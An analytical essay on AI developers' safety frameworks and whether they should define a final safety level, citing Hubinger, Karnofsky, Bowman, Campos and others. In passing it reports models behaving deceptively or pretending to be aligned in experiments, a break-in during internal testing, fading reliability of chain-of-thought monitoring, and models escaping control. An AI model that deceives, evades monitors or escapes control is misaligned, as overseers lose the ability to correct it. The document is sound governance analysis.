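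In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this means a model might not reach critical, Meta's highest level, if other companies' models already offered the same help. The threshold for that level could then rise as the rest of the industry advanced, without any change to the text.

When a model crosses one of Amazon's critical thresholds, the development team applies "appropriate safeguards", and Amazon may hold back the model's release. METR did not find a similar condition for halting development. This matters most for automated AI research, one of the three risks Amazon covers, because a model that speeds up research can be dangerous before it is released.

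xAI relies more on numbers than most other developers. Its framework describes quantitative thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize" to manage malicious use and loss of control. A number is easier for outsiders to check than a phrase such as "severe scale", but the wording leaves xAI free not to use it. A benchmark also has a maximum score, which can make a scale look complete when it is not. Two models could both score 100 percent and still differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

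Magic wrote only illustrative thresholds for its four risks. A model would cross the biology threshold, for example, if it enabled a malicious non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert to make a new biological threat. Magic promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models.

METR defines a condition for halting development as a commitment to stop if dangerous capabilities appear before the appropriate mitigations can be put in place. At Meta, Microsoft and Magic, the halt would therefore end once adequate safeguards were in place.

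Concern about loss of control has spread since the first frameworks. Meta's earlier framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added loss of control as a third area. The South Korean company Naver also covers loss of control, although METR did not count it among the companies with capability thresholds. Listing the risk does not commit a developer to showing that its models are aligned.

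The EU rule on unreached tiers applies to some of these companies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon and Microsoft as signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Magic are not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act if it covers their models, but they can choose another way to show compliance. A company that has not signed could in principle declare its top level final, though it would still have to convince regulators that its risk management was adequate.

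### The four questions

1. **What is the highest defined level?** The EU Code and the two state laws do not define one. In OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework it is Tier 3. Microsoft and Meta's version 1.1 stop at critical, and Amazon has its Critical Capability Thresholds. Magic and xAI set thresholds for each type of risk.

2. **Are its safeguards specified?** Signatories of the EU Code have to outline the safeguards for every tier, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. California and New York leave the choice of safeguards to developers. OpenAI sets no specific requirement for Tier 3 in loss of control and applies its general rule on acceptable risk.

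3. **Does any level require evidence of alignment?** The EU Code requires companies to test how their models tend to behave, but not to obtain a particular result. The state laws require reports of some deceptive behaviour after it occurs. OpenAI describes a model at Tier 3 that would be very hard to justify by other means, but does not say that it would require evidence of alignment.

4. **Has anyone stated when they would need no further level?** Neither the Code nor the state laws contain such a condition, and a declared last level is not among the nine elements that METR found in common across the frameworks. The EU Code goes furthest in the other direction, because a signatory whose model reaches the top tier has to define another one.

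## Whether a framework should define a final level

The debate over whether to define the upper safety levels began in the autumn of 2023, within weeks of Anthropic's first policy. Defenders of the new policies thought nobody yet knew enough to write those levels. Critics feared that developers would write them too late or too vaguely to constrain anyone. Later events have given both sides some support.

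### Why developers left the top open

Anthropic deliberately left its upper levels undefined because it expected anything it wrote about such distant models to become outdated. When it rewrote the policy in 2026, Anthropic noted that in September 2023 people had used language models mostly through chat windows. By early 2026, the models could browse the web, run code, operate computers and carry out long tasks by themselves, and each new ability had brought new risks.

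Karnofsky had expected something similar. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he described work on if-then commitments as prototyping and warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived a year or two later. He added that the most important risks might be ones nobody had thought of. He still thought planning was useful, because some measures, such as strong security for model weights, would help against many threats. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that releasing early versions and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough.

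Chain-of-thought monitoring shows how a list of controls can go out of date. Anthropic could hardly have included it in a 2023 list, since the first reasoning models reached the public a year later. By early 2025, Google DeepMind was proposing it as the safeguard for its first misalignment level. A list written then might have depended on it too heavily, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later reported in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company could rely on it less and less.

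This counts against fixed lists of controls, but a required outcome, such as being able to detect attempted sabotage, would have stayed relevant throughout.

Too much detail can also cause problems. Samuel Bowman discussed the trade-off in a 2024 checklist for AI safety. If a company's commitments are too lax, it runs unacceptable risks, and if they are too vague, outsiders have little reason to trust them. But commitments that are too strict can force an unnecessary pause and damage the company's credibility, and detailed ones can tie it to demanding work on the wrong problem.

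A different argument is that alignment may have no point at which it is solved. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether a model tries to achieve the goal in front of it) from value alignment (whether it keeps to broader principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar). Value alignment depends on how well a model applies its training to new settings. Those settings keep changing, partly because models increasingly deal with other AI systems, so a model that is aligned well enough for this year's uses may not be aligned well enough for next year's.

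People can still set a threshold for something that varies by degree. US regulators require reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. A developer could choose a tolerable risk of catastrophic misalignment in the same way. It would then have to measure that risk and, for a final level, show that the result held for models far more capable than any it had tested. Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalize and probably will not have one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. This is the best argument against defining a final level, which would depend on such a theory.

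### A gap for the last gate

Evan Hubinger's post *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), one of the best-known defences of scaling policies, included a final threshold. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, thought researchers could test fairly reliably what a model could do if it tried, but had no comparable way to test what it would try to do.

At first this would not matter much, because developers could show that their models were too weak to take over. Once a model might be strong enough, they would have to show that they understood it well enough to rule out hidden aims. Nobody knew how to do that, so Hubinger wanted every policy to contain an explicit gap at this point. Meanwhile, governments would turn the voluntary policies into law. If researchers learned to understand models in time, regulators would fill the gap with a test of that understanding.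 Otherwise, developers would have to stop scaling and move their resources into interpretability.

Hubinger left the test open but set a top to the scale, describing understanding as the final hard gate. He also urged people who wanted a pause to write the condition for ending it into the scaling policies.

Some readers worried about the pressure for concrete criteria. One compared it with neuroscience, where researchers measure reaction times and brain activity and call the relationship between them attention, although they still don't know what attention is. AI developers might likewise adopt whatever safety measure was available and overestimate what it showed. Hubinger replied that he was asking for concrete tests only of capabilities, and had said clearly that good tests of safety did not yet exist.

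Others thought the gap was too large. A participant in the 2023 dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions." A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested, as a compromise, that Anthropic publish its best current safety argument for ASL-4 and explain why it was not good enough, so that outsiders could see how far the company was from a solution. Roger Grosse's sketches did part of this a year later, though not as company policy.

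The plan would work only if developers stopped when they reached the gap and could not fill it. Karnofsky, who went on to lead Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, has since denied in an interview, quoted by a later commenter on the post, that scaling policies were ever promises to pause regardless of what other companies did. Another commenter disputes this by citing the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic measured risk against a world without other advanced AI systems and wrote that competitors' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. The text reads like a promise to stop alone if necessary, although Williams and Freund note that it had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency.

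One commenter found Hubinger's post mostly reasonable in retrospect but rejected its title. The commenter thought that voluntary policies had not turned out to be "pauses done right", but that policies that governments enforce, perhaps internationally, could be.

### The case for fixing the condition early

Hubinger's reason for acting early also counts against leaving a gap. He argued that companies and governments will more readily give up value they might gain in the future than value they already have. A developer can therefore accept a strict condition on a distant model more easily than the same condition on a model it has already paid to train and expects to earn money from.

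Some later events fit this. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level less than two months before it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI published its safety goals for GPT-6 Astra in the same announcement as the Critical rating. But both companies can amend their frameworks, so an earlier text would not have bound them. Its main benefit would have been to make any retreat from it easier to see.

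Supporters of scaling policies mostly accept this limit. Karnofsky wrote in the primer that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even the preliminary policies reduced risk by creating urgency about protective measures and making a pause more likely, but that they were not a substitute for regulation.

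A more recent post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, considers how writing commitments late affects standards. It uses the example of a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause if an AI appeared to deceive people, showed misaligned behaviour or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close, and the post argues that developers should now act as if they had made that commitment. The example suggests that people get used to warning signs. It also shows that an early trigger can be crude, since models have shown deceptive behaviour in experiments long before they could do catastrophic damage with it.

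#### Starting from an acceptable risk

Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, argued in 2023 that AI developers should have first decided how much risk was acceptable and then worked out how to stay below that limit, as companies in other dangerous industries do. Anthropic had instead called some dangers "unlikely", which could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. As an example of a definite limit, Campos gave a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity.

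A limit like this could apply at every capability level, so a developer could set it long before knowing which safeguards it would need. It would also make people consider how much small probabilities matter. One commenter on Hubinger's post would not assume that the risk of extinction from each tenfold increase in computing power was below 1 percent. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

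The obvious objection is that any estimate would be a guess. Campos answered that nuclear engineers in the 1970s had the same problem with accidents that had hardly ever happened, and got better at estimating them with practice. The comparison only partly supports his answer because, as he stressed, engineers understand how a reactor works and how it can fail, whereas nobody understands AI models nearly as well.

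Campos also doubted that developers would strengthen weak policies in time. He asked for an example of an industry that had done so within about five years, and noted that aviation had needed decades and many crashes. A defender of scaling policies replied that governments would get many more chances to improve the rules as AI became more important to the economy.

So far, the EU, California and New York have adopted laws that draw on the companies' frameworks, but Anthropic has weakened its promises about its future models.

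#### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Learning by doing works only if people can recover from their mistakes. Bowman expects that once models are broadly superhuman, so much will be happening so fast that a developer that has not already solved the main safety problems will be unlikely to recover from a major error.

OpenAI is more optimistic about iteration. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the steady growth in models' usefulness as an advantage for safety because it gives society time to understand and adapt to them. But the forum discussion *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* compares scaling policies to stopping just before the edge of a cliff. That requires knowing where the edge is, and developers have repeatedly been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

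If capabilities grow without sudden jumps, as Google DeepMind assumes, a developer may have enough warning that it doesn't need to write the condition years in advance. It must still write the condition before training the first model whose failure nobody could correct, and it may not recognize that model beforehand.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the danger from smarter-than-human AI, thought developers should not scale up by default. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he objected that they did so, and that even the most conscientious gave only vague conditions for stopping. He would have preferred them to promise not to scale unless they really needed to, and to name the signs of such a need. He also asked what anyone planned to do if the leading developers found that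 they could not proceed safely and smaller groups were close behind.

Hubinger sympathized with people who wanted a complete stop but did not think it was realistic yet, because companies and governments would have to give up too much immediate value. Karnofsky raised the related concern that careful developers might obey the rules while careless ones moved ahead. Neither point resolves Soares's question about what to do when a problem can't be solved in time.

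However, Soares's own argument does not support a final level based on alignment. He doubted that companies or regulators could judge progress on alignment, and he favoured an indefinite halt while people explored alternatives such as enhancing human intelligence. If he is right, a level that ends when alignment is "solved" could be worse than no such level, because a developer could wrongly declare success and continue.

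### How far one level ahead reaches

Anthropic's original rule was to define the next level before reaching the current one. The numbers here illustrate when such a rule can fail and do not describe any real model.

Suppose a developer measures capability on a scale where safety Level 2 begins at 20 points, Level 3 at 30 and Level 4 at 40. Its best model is in Level 2, and the developer has defined Level 3 but not Level 4. If the next model it evaluates scores 40 or more, that model is above every level the developer has defined.

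- A jump of 10 points or less cannot take the model that far, because the current model is below 30.
- A jump of 20 points or more always does, because the current model is at 20 or higher.
- For anything in between, the result depends on the current model's score. A jump of 12 points is enough if the current model is at 28 or above.

The size of the jump depends on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them:

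| Progress | Tests every three months | Tests every six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points a month | 6-point jump: never above the defined levels | 12-point jump: above them if the current model is at 28 or more |
| 4 points a month | 12-point jump: above them if the current model is at 28 or more | 24-point jump: always above them |
| 8 points a month | 24-point jump: always above them | 48-point jump: always above them, and in Level 6 or higher |

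Doubling the speed of progress has the same effect as testing half as often. Defining two levels ahead would help, since only a jump of more than 20 points could then cause trouble. But another doubling or two would use up that margin.

A developer can keep the jumps between tests small by testing after a fixed gain in capability instead of a fixed period. Anthropic's 2023 testing rule used effective compute in a similar way, although effective compute is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

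Frequent tests would not give the developer more time to build safeguards. Suppose the safeguards for each level take 12 months to build. If capability rises by 2 points a month, it rises by 24 points in those 12 months, so the developer has to start work two or three levels ahead. At 8 points a month, it rises by 96 points, and the developer has to start nine or ten levels ahead. Nobody could specify safeguards for models that many levels ahead, so in practice the developer would have to slow down.

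Capabilities do not advance along a single line, and levels are not evenly spaced. But large steps do happen. For example, OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rose from High for GPT-5.6 Sol to Critical for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

If a framework defined a final level, some rule would apply however far a model jumped. A developer could get the same benefit by promising to stop whenever a model is above the highest level for which the developer has finished the safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a rule close to this at its Critical level. A default stop is much easier to write than a final level because the developer does not need to know in advance what would end the stop. The developer still has to decide that eventually, and people have proposed several answers.

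### Three proposed end conditions

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) includes the principle that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them."

Two weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Supporters included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute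 has collected more than 71,000 signatures.

A third condition in Bowman's checklist is that developers solve alignment, or something nearly as hard, before they build substantially superhuman AI.

| | OpenAI's principle | Statement on Superintelligence | Bowman's checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What must someone show? | People can robustly align and control superintelligent systems | Scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Researchers have fully solved the core problems of alignment, or a related problem that rules out a catastrophic loss of control |
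| Who judges? | Not specified | Scientists and the public, but no particular body | The developer and its board, preferably with trusted outside organisations |
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody at present, though it is meant for everyone | Nobody at present, but a ban would bind every developer | Nobody, since Bowman wrote in a personal capacity |
| What has to wait? | Deployment | Development | The transition to broadly superhuman AI |

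#### OpenAI's principle

OpenAI could add its principle to a framework fairly easily, because the principle is already close to an if-then commitment. OpenAI would have to define superintelligence, describe a test for alignment and control, and say who decides. The 2025 post does none of this, though OpenAI did write that accountability to public institutions should be the priority and that several governments might need to coordinate.

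The principle would also have to cover more than deployment. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so waiting to release a superintelligent model would not be enough.

As a possible final level, the principle has one advantage over a test of a single model, because it concerns people's ability to align and control superintelligent systems, and a good method might work on later models too. But a method that works on the first superintelligent systems could fail on much more capable ones. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that it did not know how to think about systems able to do tasks that would take a person centuries.

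#### The Statement on Superintelligence

The statement is stricter than OpenAI's principle because it would stop development as well as deployment, and a company could not decide for itself that it had met the conditions. It is also the closest of the three, in form, to a final level, because the ban would end once both conditions were met, with no further test required in the text.

It would be hard to say when that had happened, because scientists could disagree about how broad a consensus has to be and whose opinion counts. Public support is easier to measure. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' polling, in which 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. These figures suggest that developers were far from having strong public support for going ahead, although someone could support the ban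 without opposing superintelligence forever.

A single company could promise to wait until both conditions are met. It would then no longer control the decision, but it would probably fall behind competitors that made no such promise. The signatories are asking for a prohibition, which governments would have to impose.

Governments could also lift a ban gradually. They might let developers take a limited step when the risk was clearly negligible, then stop them again until researchers could show that the next step was safe. Scientists would probably agree more easily about one step than about superintelligence in general. But such a system would have no final level, since each step would need its own approval.

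#### Bowman's checklist

Bowman divided the future into three periods. In the first, developers prepare for AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. In the second, they have such AI and use it to help with safety research. In the third, their models are broadly superhuman and require ASL-5 precautions.

He thought developers could start the second period with imperfect alignment and tolerate some risk, because they would not yet trust AI with the most important decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. Before the third period, they would need to have "fully, perfectly solved" the core challenges of alignment, or fully solved a related problem such as corrigibility (making an AI reliably accept correction from people).

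Bowman left the checklist for the third period empty because he hoped people would have nothing left to do. He hoped automated systems would be better suited to any remaining safety research, and institutions with democratic legitimacy would make the major decisions. ASL-5 was also blank in Anthropic's 2023 policy, but for a different reason.

This comes closer to a final level than anything in the companies' frameworks, but Bowman still expected superhuman models to need extremely strong safeguards. He also expected AI systems to do much of the work of solving alignment, so people would have to know that those systems were trustworthy before relying on the result.

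One reader replied that Bowman had not described any concrete research that might plausibly achieve a perfect solution. The reader proposed that developers meet a lower bar by building AI systems that people could safely trust with difficult, high-stakes questions even when they could not check the answers. These systems would need to be at least as trustworthy as well-regarded human experts, but preferably not much smarter than them. Developers would then try to delay substantially superhuman AI for several years.

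That condition might be easier to meet because it concerns models closer to human level. But it does not settle whether superhuman models are safe, and leaves much of that question to the AI systems that people have decided to trust.

A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog casts doubt on the stronger condition too. It says researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know if they have succeeded. A developer that solved the problem but could not tell that it had would still not meet Bowman's condition.

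#### A test for the three conditions

Bowman suggested a useful test for safety policies and named it after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. If another developer adopts the policy and puts someone in charge who thinks most concerns about advanced AI are nonsense, outsiders should still be able to expect safe behaviour, or at least a failure that everyone can see.

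OpenAI's principle would not pass as written, because the sceptic could decide that existing controls were robust. Bowman's condition has the same weakness unless someone specifies what would count as a full solution. The statement does better because the company would not make the decision, but a credible body would need to make it instead.

### What a developer could commit to now

A developer could set the required outcome now, commit to stopping unless it can show that outcome, and leave the exact test until later. For example, it could promise not to train a model capable of escaping human control until it can show that the chance of the model trying to do so is below a stated limit. If it has no accepted way to show this, it would have to wait. This would combine the gap in Hubinger's plan with the kind of numerical limit Campos wanted.

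A level that requires the developer to make a new safety argument for each model would not be final. Arguing for one model at a time is probably as much as anyone can justify without a theory of how alignment carries over to more capable systems. Pachocki describes a similar process of building up safety cases for increasingly capable AI.

Someone outside the company should judge those arguments. A commenter on Hubinger's post imagined a board of suitably cautious experts who would decide whether training a system would be good for the world, but doubted that any developer would agree to it. Pachocki wants the companies' frameworks to become widely mandated safety bars, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

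If researchers never find an acceptable test, the default stop becomes permanent. Hubinger wrote in 2023 that the best way to bring about a complete halt might be a scaling policy with essentially impossible thresholds. A company could not credibly promise such a halt on its own, because it could amend its policy as soon as stopping became expensive.
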